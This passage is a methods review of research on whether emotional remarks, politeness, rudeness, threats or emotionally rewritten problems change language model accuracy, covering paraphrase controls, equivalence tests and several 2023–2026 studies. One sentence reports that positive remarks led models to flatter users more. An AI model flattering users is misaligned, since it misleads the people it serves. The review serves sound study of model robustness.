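Chun and Elkins use controls of this kind in their study of rule-bound decisions. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that without them, a model's sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for gender bias. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer on 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

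A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much text as the edit under study. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. The flip rate rose from 6 percent when a paraphrase changed 5 percent of the text to 14 percent when it changed 60 percent. They therefore matched each paraphrase to the edit by the amount of text changed. As a second control, they put the same sentence before each case: "A family member came with me to the appointment."

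They then repeated part of an earlier study in which models had seemed sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Repeat runs alone were not an adequate baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeat runs did, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with paraphrases.

In the main analysis, only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than the paraphrase had. All five involved the smaller of two models and a "colorful" style with exclamations and words such as "really", the edit closest to an emotional rewrite. Running so many tests requires a stricter threshold, because 1 in 20 tests of a harmless edit will give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.004, so the p-value of 0.008 in the example above would not be significant.

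Researchers should also compare the emotional version directly with the control. Suppose a model gets 8 problems wrong after an angry rewrite and 5 wrong after a calm paraphrase, all of which it had originally answered correctly, and neither version corrects any wrong answers. The p-values are 0.008 and 0.06, so only the angry rewrite's effect is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But the two differ by only three problems, which is weak evidence that anger does more harm than paraphrasing.

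As a positive control, Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87 percent of cases for the smaller model and 96 percent for the larger one, so their method can detect a strong effect. They also asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should not change the answer. On most measures, the age change had no more effect than a paraphrase.

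Positive controls can also show that a model's answers are stable for the wrong reason. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) removed a line from customer support tickets so that two priority levels fit equally well. A commercial model called Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 89 percent. The correct response to Golsefid's unanswerable problems is a refusal instead of a number. The four tested models reliably noticed when essential information was missing, but often calculated an answer when the premise was impossible.

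### Failing to find an effect

A p-value of 0.22 doesn't show that a rewording is harmless. In the second case above, the 95 percent interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a drop of 4.8, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one. Small tests give even wider intervals. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 15 of 20 flawed items with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another. The p-value was 0.38, but the interval for the difference ran from −7 to +37 points.

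One way to judge a test is by the smallest effect it could reliably detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates this as 2.8 times the standard error, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of that size. For the second case above, the smallest such effect is about 4 points.

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data provide strong enough evidence that it is smaller. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) says this method "shifts the burden of proof".

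The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop as large as the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large. With a 5 percent threshold for each, both tests succeed if the whole 90 percent interval lies inside the margin. That interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points in the first case above and from −0.3 to 4.3 in the second, so both models pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3.

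The first model's drop is therefore both statistically significant and smaller than 5 points. These findings don't conflict, and with enough data they will often occur together. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect will be statistically significant.

The outcome depends on the margin, so researchers should set and justify it before they see the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its stronger and weaker groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Reporting the smallest margin that the data pass rules out larger effects, but it doesn't show that any remaining effect is too small to matter.

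For rewritten problems, the margin should also be larger than the share of faulty rewrites. Small margins require a lot of data. If 8 percent of results change and the true drop is zero, a test needs about 6,900 problems to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the drop is within 1 point.

### Easy problems and memorized ones

A test has a ceiling effect when a model solves nearly every problem in every wording, so the results can't show whether wording would matter on harder problems. Several models in *TEMPER* solve 99 percent of the original MultiArith problems. On GSM8K, GPT-5.4's accuracy falls only from 97.0 to 95.8 percent when the problems are worded emotionally, a drop that Dokme and colleagues describe as close to the noise floor.

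Harder problems are the best remedy. Looking at errors as well as accuracy also helps, because a small drop in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. If accuracy on 400 problems falls from 95 to 93 percent, errors rise from 20 to 28, or by 40 percent.

Flip rates can also miss an edit's effect when a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. On one of the medical questions that Yang and colleagues used, the smaller model gave the same answer in 99 of 100 cases. An edit could lower its confidence in "yes" from 95 to 85 percent without changing any of its answers.

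To detect such shifts, they compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer before the edit (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q

KL(P‖M) measures how far P is from M, and is the sum of P · log(P/M) over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. The shift from 95 to 85 percent gives a JSD of about 0.02. The method works for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but doesn't suit long written solutions. It also needs probabilities that many commercial models don't provide.

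Memorization can cause the opposite error by making a harmless rewording look harmful. If GSM8K was in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may recall some answers from the original wording. Any rewrite can disrupt that recall and lower accuracy, even if the tone has no effect.

Non-emotional paraphrases partly test whether memorization explains the drop in accuracy, since they should disrupt recall too. In *TEMPER*, paraphrases of about the same length as the emotional versions changed accuracy by about 1 point on average, in no consistent direction. But the paraphrase of the Elvis problem keeps nearly all of the original text and inserts words such as "initially" and "steadily", so a model that had memorized the problem might still recognize it. Dokme and colleagues also rewrote problems in archaic and bureaucratic language, and neither caused a drop.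 This is better evidence against memorization because these rewrites change the style of the whole problem.

Sharma and colleagues rule out memorization by using programs that generate new test items and work out the correct answers from explicit rules, so neither the original nor the reworded version can have been in the training data. When only a public collection is available, researchers can compare the emotional rewrite with a calm rewrite that differs just as much from the original. A model that had memorized the original would then have little advantage on either version.

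## Emotional remarks added to an unchanged problem

Research on adding emotional remarks to an unchanged problem began as an attempt to make models more accurate. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven phrases, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them one at a time after a task's instructions. They called the method EmotionPrompt. Across six models, they reported a relative gain of 8 percent on 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 115 percent on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

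Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NegativePrompt*, then tried ten discouraging phrases, with wording such as "weak point" and "beyond your skill", on the same 45 tasks. They reported gains of 12.89 and 46.25 percent. If both papers were right, either encouraging or belittling a model would make it more accurate.

All four figures are for the best phrase, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores. The average phrase had a much smaller effect. The table shows scores for human-written instructions, averaged over the models.

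| Method and tasks | No phrase | Average phrase | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| The same, with worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| EmotionPrompt, BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| The same, with worked examples | 59.47 | 64.15 | 67.62 |
| NegativePrompt, BIG-Bench | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |

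The 115 percent matches the mean of the best phrase's two relative gains, which were 17 percent with the human-written instructions in the table and 213 percent with program-written instructions. The second gain looks large because the score started at only 2.39 and rose to 7.47, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. Averaging the gains in the same way reproduces the other three figures.

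Picking the best of several phrases produces a gain even if none of them works. If eleven useless phrases each shift a score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above the model's true score.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, averaged over all eleven phrases and got a BIG-Bench gain of 4.42 percent instead of 115 percent. They then tested six models on 750 questions, hand-picked to exclude faulty ones, and added one of the original phrases to each at random. Accuracy rose by 1 percent (p = 0.74). The test could detect some effects, since repeating the question significantly helped two Llama models. But it also found no benefit from asking for step-by-step reasoning, so its null results don't prove that a technique never works.

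The gains are harder to dismiss when the prompt includes worked examples. In that setting, which Vaugrante and colleagues didn't test, the average phrase added 2.1 points in EmotionPrompt and 4.7 in NegativePrompt. Picking the best phrase can't explain an average gain. But neither EmotionPrompt nor NegativePrompt tested a plain remark with no emotion or instruction in it, so any extra sentence might have had the same effect.

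### Six emotions on six benchmarks

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, studied remarks in which users express their own feelings. GPT-4o wrote a short sentence for each question in each of six emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. The sentences could be rude but could not change the question's facts. For example, the sad version of a question about saving for a vacation begins "I feel like crying over this mess." Zhao and colleagues put each sentence before its question and gave the combined prompt to Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 0, without worked examples.

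Most changes in accuracy were small. Accuracy changed least on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It changed slightly more on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on OpenBookQA, which tests common sense. Accuracy on OpenBookQA tended to fall a little. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, some emotions lowered some models' accuracy.

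The results varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was consistently best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters more when the task already involves reasoning about people. For instance, a model might take the user's remark as a clue about how someone in the story feels. But they report no repeat runs, so some of the variation could be noise.

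On GSM8K they also moved the remark to the middle or end of the problem and tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS. The table gives the lowest and highest change in accuracy across the six emotions, in percentage points.

| Model | Remark before | Remark in the middle | Remark after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.35 to +0.45 | −0.66 to +0.23 | −0.90 to −0.43 |
| GPT-OSS | −1.80 to +0.23 | −1.27 to −0.27 | −1.20 to −0.60 |
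| Llama 3.3 | −0.38 to +0.12 | −0.53 to −0.18 | −0.38 to +0.30 |
| Qwen3 | −0.19 to +0.22 | −0.30 to +0.67 | −0.68 to +0.39 |

The position of the remark made little difference. The largest drop in accuracy was 1.8 percentage points, or about 24 of the 1,319 test problems, for GPT-OSS when an angry remark came before the problem. Emotional rewrites of the same problems lowered accuracy more than the remarks did in nearly every case.

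On MedQA, Zhao and colleagues also compared "I am angry" with "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry", and did the same for the other emotions. Here too, accuracy changed only slightly, and it didn't fall steadily as the wording grew stronger. Even the strongest of these statements is mild, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of sustained abuse.

To check whether GPT-4o's remarks were unusual, four graduate students wrote their own for 250 MedQA questions. The students' remarks were often calmer. For one question, a student wrote "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", while GPT-4o wrote "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" Qwen3-14B's accuracy was similar with the students' remarks and with GPT-4o's. But only 219 of the questions had usable answers, and if 8 percent of results changed between versions, the test could reliably detect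 only differences of about 5 percentage points or more.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

An emotional remark can help on some questions and hurt on others even when its average effect is near zero. Zhao and colleagues tried to use this variation with EmotionRL, a small program that reads a question and chooses which of the six emotional remarks to put before it.

To train EmotionRL, they first ran the language model on every training question with all six emotions. The reward rₖ is 1 if the model answered correctly with emotion k and 0 if it didn't. With the settings they used, each emotion's weight for that question is:

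wₖ = exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

If only the angry and happy remarks led to correct answers, those two emotions each get a weight of 0.29 and the other four each get 0.11. A small neural network learns to predict these weights from a numerical summary of the question's meaning. For a new question, it picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the unchanged language model answers once.

If all six remarks lead to a correct answer, or none does, every weight is one sixth and the question gives no reason to prefer one emotion over another. This is probably true of most GSM8K questions, since the models solve about 95 percent of them with or without a remark.

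Zhao and colleagues tested EmotionRL on five of the benchmarks, leaving out BIG-Bench Hard because it has no standard training set. On all five, EmotionRL scored at least as high as the average for fixed emotions. This is better evidence than the result for EmotionPrompt's best phrase, because EmotionRL chooses an emotion before it has the answer. But the average is easy to match because it includes the emotions that do worst. A stricter test would compare EmotionRL with the single emotion that did best in training, and with a program that chooses among six unemotional remarks.

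In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and offers of payment on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Some prompts sharply changed results on individual questions, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which prompts would help on which questions.

Even if EmotionRL's gains are real, a model whose answers did not change with emotional wording would gain nothing from it. It also does not help a user whose own message is angry, because it adds a remark but leaves the angry wording in place.

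### Politeness and rudeness

Studies of politeness also put remarks before unchanged questions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) drew attention for finding that GPT-4o did better when the prompt was rude. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same remarks on many more questions. Dobariya and Kumar then ran a larger study under the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), and followed it with one that used remarks of similar length, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). All four studies used multiple-choice questions and ran each prompt ten times.

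| Study | Questions | Models | Tones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobariya and Kumar (2025) | 50 | 1 | 5 | 80.8% when very polite, 84.8% when very rude |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,446 | 3 | 3 | Very rude usually slightly worse |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026), first part | The same 50 | 4 | 5 | On GPT-4o, 82.2% when very polite, 82.6% when very rude |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026), second part | 570 | 4 | 7 | Best and worst tones 1.3 to 12.5 points apart |
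| Kumar and Dobariya | The same 570 | 4 | 7 | Best and worst tones 0.8 to 3.0 points apart |

The 4-point gap in the first study is two questions out of 50. If a model got two more questions right and nothing else changed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5. Dobariya and Kumar reported a p-value of 0.0 because they compared the scores of ten runs on the same 50 questions. Their test shows that the gap recurs on those questions, but not that it would appear on others. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o in February 2026, the gap was 0.4 points, and they attributed most of the remaining differences between tones to noise.

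Cai and colleagues took one of their rude remarks, "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", from the 50-question study. They calculated their confidence intervals across questions, which addresses whether a result would hold for new ones. They made 54 comparisons across six subjects, three models and three pairs of tones, and 4 were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, when about 3 would be expected by chance.

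All four were in philosophy or law, and Cai and colleagues conclude that tone matters more in the humanities. The best evidence is that Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower on humanities questions with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. The interval runs from 0.7 to 3.1 points, narrow enough that the result would remain significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons of this broader type. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect anywhere.

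The largest effects were on the 570 questions that Dobariya and Kumar took from 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 70.9 percent with no remark and 60.5 percent after extravagant flattery. GPT-5-nano fell from 82.4 percent to 71.2 percent after threats such as "I will destroy you". The flattery result would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.00000001 in a test that compared individual questions). But the flattering and threatening remarks were several sentences long, while the neutral prompt had no remark at all, so the extra text itself might have lowered the scores.

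Kumar and Dobariya then wrote a remark of 18 to 25 words for every tone, including neutral. They also told the models to write out their reasoning. The table shows the gap in points between the best-scoring and worst-scoring tones before and after these changes.

| Model | Original remarks | Similar length, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 |
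| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 |

The two largest gaps mostly disappeared. The wording, the length and the reasoning instruction all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. It does show that the earlier gaps were not a fixed response to flattery or threats.

Response length varied more than accuracy. Flash Lite's responses were 44 percent shorter with the neutral remark than with the polite one. Kumar and Dobariya attribute such differences to tone, but some of the remarks also include instructions about how much to write, which the model may simply be following. The rude remark includes "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the neutral one includes a request for a single letter.

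Differences between subjects are less certain. Dobariya and Kumar found that tone affected Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39 of the 57 subjects, but each subject had only ten questions, so one answer can change a subject's accuracy by 10 percentage points. They acknowledge this limitation.

For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. In Spanish, all five models scored highest after blunt, challenging prompts. In Hindi, deferential prompts had the highest average score, though not for every model. The scores combine eight automatic measures, including readability, conciseness and toxicity, none of which checks whether an answer is correct. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* (2025) also graded responses on several qualities at once, and its results favored neutral prompts for reliability. Studies like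 these may show that tone affects how a model writes, but they can't show whether it affects the model's ability to solve a problem.

### A larger test with hypotheses set in advance

In *Sticks and Stones*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these studies are too small to support their claims. They criticize studies with fewer than 50 observations per condition, no hypotheses set in advance, and no comparison of the same questions across conditions. By their count, EmotionPrompt's gains of 8 to 115 percent are based on only 13 to 20 items.

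Their own experiment compared two theories. One predicts that praise lowers accuracy by making models too eager to please, and the other predicts that threats lower it through something like stress. They set four hypotheses before running 28,000 trials on five leading models of 2026 and four reasoning benchmarks. Of these, 12,000 had positive remarks, 12,000 had negative ones and 4,000 were neutral. The emotional remarks had three levels of intensity.

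Accuracy after positive and negative remarks differed by 0.04 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to +0.42. The interval is narrow enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. The analysis accounts for questions being repeated across conditions.

Scores with either kind of remark were 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral baseline of 88.9 percent. The p-value was about 0.02 but rose to 0.06 after a correction for testing several hypotheses, so the evidence for a loss is suggestive at best. Joshi and colleagues then tested an unemotional distracting remark, and the result was consistent with irrelevant text causing the loss. They call this control exploratory because they added it after seeing the main results.

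Joshi and colleagues' experiment tests for an average difference between praise and threats, so it could miss opposite effects in different models that cancel out. For example, Patel and Liang (2026) found in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that positive remarks led to more accurate and less toxic answers than negative ones, but also to more flattery of the user. That could be true of the models they tested, but Joshi and colleagues' interval suggests that any general advantage in accuracy is small.

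This criticism undermines the main gains reported for EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt, as well as the 2025 finding that rudeness helps. The subject-by-subject differences in Gemini 2.5 Flash and the comparison of human and machine-written remarks are also based on too few questions. Cai and colleagues' result for Llama in the humanities is more convincing, though it concerns one model and a loss of about 2 points. The large drops in Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano are also too consistent to be chance, but tone may not be the cause.

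Zhao and colleagues found only small changes on GSM8K, and this finding is among the most secure because they tested more than a thousand problems, six emotions and four models. GPT-OSS lost about 1 point on average when the remark came first, close to the loss Joshi and colleagues saw. Zhao and colleagues didn't test an unemotional remark, so distraction rather than the emotion could have caused that loss.

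## Problems rewritten in emotional language

Models lose more accuracy when the sentences that state a problem's facts are rewritten in emotional language than when an emotional remark is added to the original wording. Dokme and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting by giving eighteen models 900 problems, each in its original wording and in six emotional versions. Twelve were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The other six were DeepSeek-V3 and five OpenAI models, which the researchers call "frontier" although they include the small GPT-4o-mini.

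Each model answered every version twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first on the original problems and then on the emotional versions.

| Test | Models | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open | 78.6 → 73.5 | 80.9 → 76.7 |
| GSM8K | Frontier | 96.5 → 94.2 | 96.4 → 94.0 |
| MultiArith | Open | 86.6 → 83.7 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
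| MultiArith | Frontier | 98.6 → 97.5 | 98.6 → 97.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Open | 82.5 → 76.3 | 85.5 → 81.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Frontier | 96.3 → 94.2 | 97.2 → 95.5 |

The losses vary widely between models. With the plain prompt, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 83.0 percent on MultiArith, while GPT-5.4's fell from 97.0 to 95.8 percent on GSM8K, or about 5 problems in 400. Accuracy rose in 3 of the 108 combinations of model, test and prompt. Asking for step-by-step solutions reduced the open models' average loss on GSM8K from 5.1 to 4.2 points but didn't help the frontier models. Their loss of 2.3 points raised their error rate from 3.5 to 5.8 percent, an increase of about two-thirds.

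Chance can't explain most of these drops. Dokme and colleagues calculated 95 percent intervals for fourteen of the models by resampling the problems. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the interval excluded zero for thirteen models on GSM8K and twelve on ARC-Challenge. Llama-3.2-1B, which solves about a third of the GSM8K problems in any wording, was the only model whose interval included zero on both tests. The researchers give no intervals for GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 or o3, whose drops are among the smallest.

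Disgust lowered scores the most, by an average of 6.4 points across all models and tests with the plain prompt, and by 9.8 points on ARC-Challenge. Fear lowered scores by 5.2 points on average, sadness by 4.1, anger by 2.6, surprise by 2.4 and joy by 1.9.

### From 54 miles to 234

Qwen-2.5-3B answered 234 to the disgusted version of the Elvis problem because it added the 90 miles west to the 144 miles east instead of subtracting. It used the right numbers, and its only mistake was treating the two drives as if they went in the same direction.

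However, the disgusted version changes more than the tone. It leaves out that Elvis starts from his house. It also replaces "both parts of the journey" with "both of these nauseating trips", and a reader who pictures two separate trips has more reason to add the distances. The neutral rewording leaves out the starting point too, and the model still answered 54, so the omission alone didn't cause the error. But the neutral rewording keeps "both parts", so the example can't separate the effect of disgust from the effect of the word "trips".

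The calm paraphrase doesn't settle the question either, because it only adds 11 words to the original 46, whereas the disgusted version keeps only about 26 of those words in order. The paraphrase therefore tests whether extra words confuse the model, but not whether rewritten sentences do.

### Testing whether emotion is the cause

The whole benchmark has this mismatch. Dokme and colleagues made the paraphrases by telling DeepSeek-V3 to lengthen each problem with bland filler and keep the information in the same order. For the emotional versions, they chose the rewrites least similar to the originals.

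Even these light paraphrases lowered the accuracy of the four largest open models (24 to 72 billion parameters) by an average of 2.3 points on GSM8K with the plain prompt, compared with 3.0 points for the emotional rewrites. Much of those models' loss on GSM8K may therefore come from rewording of any kind. Emotion made a clearer difference on ARC-Challenge, where the same models lost 1.4 points on paraphrases and 4.8 on emotional rewrites. The frontier models lost no accuracy on the GSM8K paraphrases.

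Added length is unlikely to explain the failures. In one set of 1,675 problems that four models solved in the original wording and failed in an emotional one, 286 of the emotional versions were no longer than the original.

Dokme and colleagues also rewrote all 900 problems in three other styles. The bureaucratic version uses legalistic sentences, and the archaic one uses Shakespearean vocabulary. The "gross but neutral" version describes things like decay and grime in a flat voice, without emotion words. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B then attempted the versions that passed a fidelity check. The table also shows perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.

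| Version | Perplexity | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 | |
| Calm paraphrase | 16.5 | About 0 |
| Bureaucratic | 8.1 | +0.3 |
| Archaic | 23.0 | None |
| Emotional | 23.0 | About −3 |
| Gross but neutral | 22.1 | About −3.5 |

The archaic version is the most useful control because it rewords whole problems and is as unexpected to the model as the emotional version. It did not lower accuracy, which is good evidence that unusual wording alone doesn't cause the drop in these two models. But the larger open models, which lost accuracy even on the calm paraphrases, were not tested on the archaic version.

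The gross version did as much harm as the emotional one, even though its narrator expresses no feeling. Dokme and colleagues conclude that emotionally loaded content competes with the facts for the model's attention. Another possibility is that any vivid but irrelevant detail has this effect, whether or not it is unpleasant. Mirzadeh and colleagues' unemotional remark about five small kiwis also caused errors. Testing a version with equally vivid but pleasant scenery would help distinguish these explanations.

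If emotion is the cause, stronger emotion should do more harm. Dokme and colleagues tested this by raising the weight λ, which makes their translator's rewrites more emotional. As λ rose from 0.02 to 70, the average loss for four models grew from 2.8 to 17.5 points, even without the rewrites that model judges considered broken. But at the higher setting the judges rejected 39 percent of the rewrites, and the second judge, GPT-4o, overruled about half of the first judge's objections. If some of the overruled objections were right, part of the larger loss comes from broken problems.

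Emotional intensity has a smaller effect in the benchmark itself. When a model had solved a problem in the original wording, it also solved 92.9 percent of the rewrites in the least emotional tenth and 89.9 percent of those in the most emotional tenth.

Scores also dropped when Dokme and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write the emotional versions directly, without the trained translator. Four models lost 3.1 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MultiArith, but nothing on ARC-Challenge, where DeepSeek's rewrites were only weakly emotional.

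### Rewrites that lose facts

Some of the failures that Dokme and colleagues print as examples may have occurred because the rewrite changed or left out information needed for the answer. In one original problem, Emily scores 16 points in the first round of a game and 33 in the second, then loses 48, which leaves her with 1. The sad version describes "a brief surge to 33 points in the second", which reads as though her total is now 33, so she would end with −15. A science question asks how splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen will benefit the environment. The original explains that the hydrogen will serve as fuel, but the sad version mentions only "a fleeting, artificial purpose", which removes the main reason to choose the option about clean resources.

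In other examples, the rewritten problem is still clear. In one, three people guess a number, and the third guess is 25 percent more than the first. The disgusted version describes the third guess as "25% more than that first putrid estimate", but Llama-3.1-8B calculated it from the second guess.

The researchers estimate that about 1 percent of rewrites change the problem. A few bad examples are consistent with that estimate, because faulty rewrites are more common among failures than in the benchmark as a whole. An error rate of that size can't explain the open models' 5-point loss on GSM8K, though it could explain most of GPT-5.4's 1.2-point loss.

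Most of the frontier models' accuracy loss on the emotional GSM8K problems remained after the translator turned the problems back into neutral language. Their average rose only from 94.2 to 95.0 percent, still 1.5 points below their score on the originals, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 95.8 percent. Lost facts or new wording therefore explain the remaining loss better than tone does. On ARC-Challenge, the same models recovered nearly all of their loss.

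Rewriting a problem doesn't have to lower a strong model's score. *VeRA* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and one new variant of each. The number of problems that both models missed fell from 28 among the originals to 10 among the variants, and each model's accuracy rose from about 97 to 98.6 percent, probably because some of the originals are flawed. A score of 97 percent may therefore be close to the highest a model can legitimately get on the original problems.

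### Why rewrites do more harm than remarks

Zhao and colleagues compared emotional remarks with emotional rewrites on GSM8K. Adding a remark lowered the scores of their four models by at most 1.8 points, while rewriting the same problems in emotional language lowered them by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The table shows the average drop for each emotion in their study and in *TEMPER*.

| Emotion | Loss in *TEMPER*, 18 models | Loss in Zhao and colleagues, 4 models |
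|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Fear | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Sadness | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Anger | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Surprise | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Joy | 2.1 | 1.8 |

If surprise is excluded, the two studies rank the emotions almost identically, although they used different rewrites and mostly different models. The losses are smaller in Zhao and colleagues' study, probably because all four of its models solve about 95 percent of the original problems, while *TEMPER* includes much weaker models.

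The effect of surprise is harder to explain. It lowered the scores of all four of Zhao and colleagues' models by between 6.6 and 7.8 points, and such similar drops suggest that the models failed on many of the same rewrites. Zhao and colleagues describe no check that the rewrites kept the original facts. If about 1 in 20 of the surprised versions changed the correct answer, that would account for the difference between surprise and the other negative emotions. The surprised versions might instead keep the facts but be confusing, for example because exclamations and rhetorical questions break up the problem. Reading the versions that all four models failed, as Thomas and Thomas did with MathCheck, would show which explanation is right.

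Both studies tested Llama 3.3-70B on GSM8K. An emotional remark before the problem changed the model's accuracy by less than half a point. Emotional rewrites lowered it by 3.1 points in *TEMPER* and by an average of 3.6 in Zhao and colleagues' study, or 2.7 excluding rewrites that express surprise. But *TEMPER*'s calm paraphrases also lowered it by 2.8 points. For this model, rewording the problem seems to matter more than the emotion in it, though 2.8 points is only 11 problems out of 400. Zhao and colleagues' study was larger but had no calm rewrites for comparison, so it can't confirm this.

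The small effect of remarks is compatible with the larger effect of rewrites because the two change a problem differently. A remark leaves every fact in place, so a model that has memorized the problem can still recognize it, whereas a rewrite can blur a fact or make a memorized problem harder to recognize. The rewrites also contain more emotional language. Zhao and colleagues' remarks had only five to eight words, while the disgusted Elvis problem has an insult or an unpleasant image in nearly every clause. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to compare calm and emotional remarks of equal length, as well as calm and emotional rewrites that change the text equally.

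### Sorting the errors

To see how the reasoning went wrong, Dokme and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,866 solutions in which four small models failed the emotional version of a math problem they had otherwise solved. Claude sorted the errors into three main types. In constraint degradation, the model drops or misreads a condition, such as the word "each". In attention competition, emotional language distracts the model from a key number or step. In premature completion, the model stops before the last step. Claude also sorted failures on the other versions, and the table shows the percentage of each version's failures that fell into each type.

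| Type of error | Original | Paraphrased | Neutralized | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint degradation | 37.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 49.0 |
| Attention competition | 4.5 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 30.0 |
| Premature completion | 6.7 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| Other | 51.0 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 12.4 |

Constraint degradation is the most common error with emotional text, but it is just as common with calm paraphrases. Only attention competition stands out, with a share 2.2 times as high for emotional versions as for paraphrases. Dokme and colleagues emphasize the comparison with the original problems, where the ratio is 6.7, but the comparison with paraphrases is fairer because both involve a changed text.

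The definition of attention competition may inflate even that ratio. A judge who sees the word "revolting" beside a misread number can easily blame the word, but can't do so when the same mistake occurs in a calm text. A stricter test would hide the problem's wording and have the judge classify only the arithmetic error. In the Elvis problem, the judge would see that the model added two distances it should have subtracted, without knowing whether the problem was written in a disgusted tone.

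### Emotion in the model's internal state

As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it at each layer of the network. Dokme and colleagues averaged the final-layer states over each problem in four models. They then measured how far each rewrite was from its original with the cosine distance:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

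The distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction. Calm paraphrases were 0.036 from the original on average and neutralized versions 0.069, while the emotional versions ranged from 0.186 for anger to 0.262 for fear. The low figure for paraphrases is further evidence that they changed the problems much less than the emotional rewrites did.

Fear and disgust moved the hidden state furthest and reduced accuracy the most, which Dokme and colleagues take as a sign that emotion interferes with reasoning. The other four emotions don't fit that pattern, since joy and surprise moved the state further than sadness and anger but reduced accuracy less. The researchers didn't measure how far the archaic or bureaucratic versions moved the state, so it's unclear whether harmless changes of style move it just as far.

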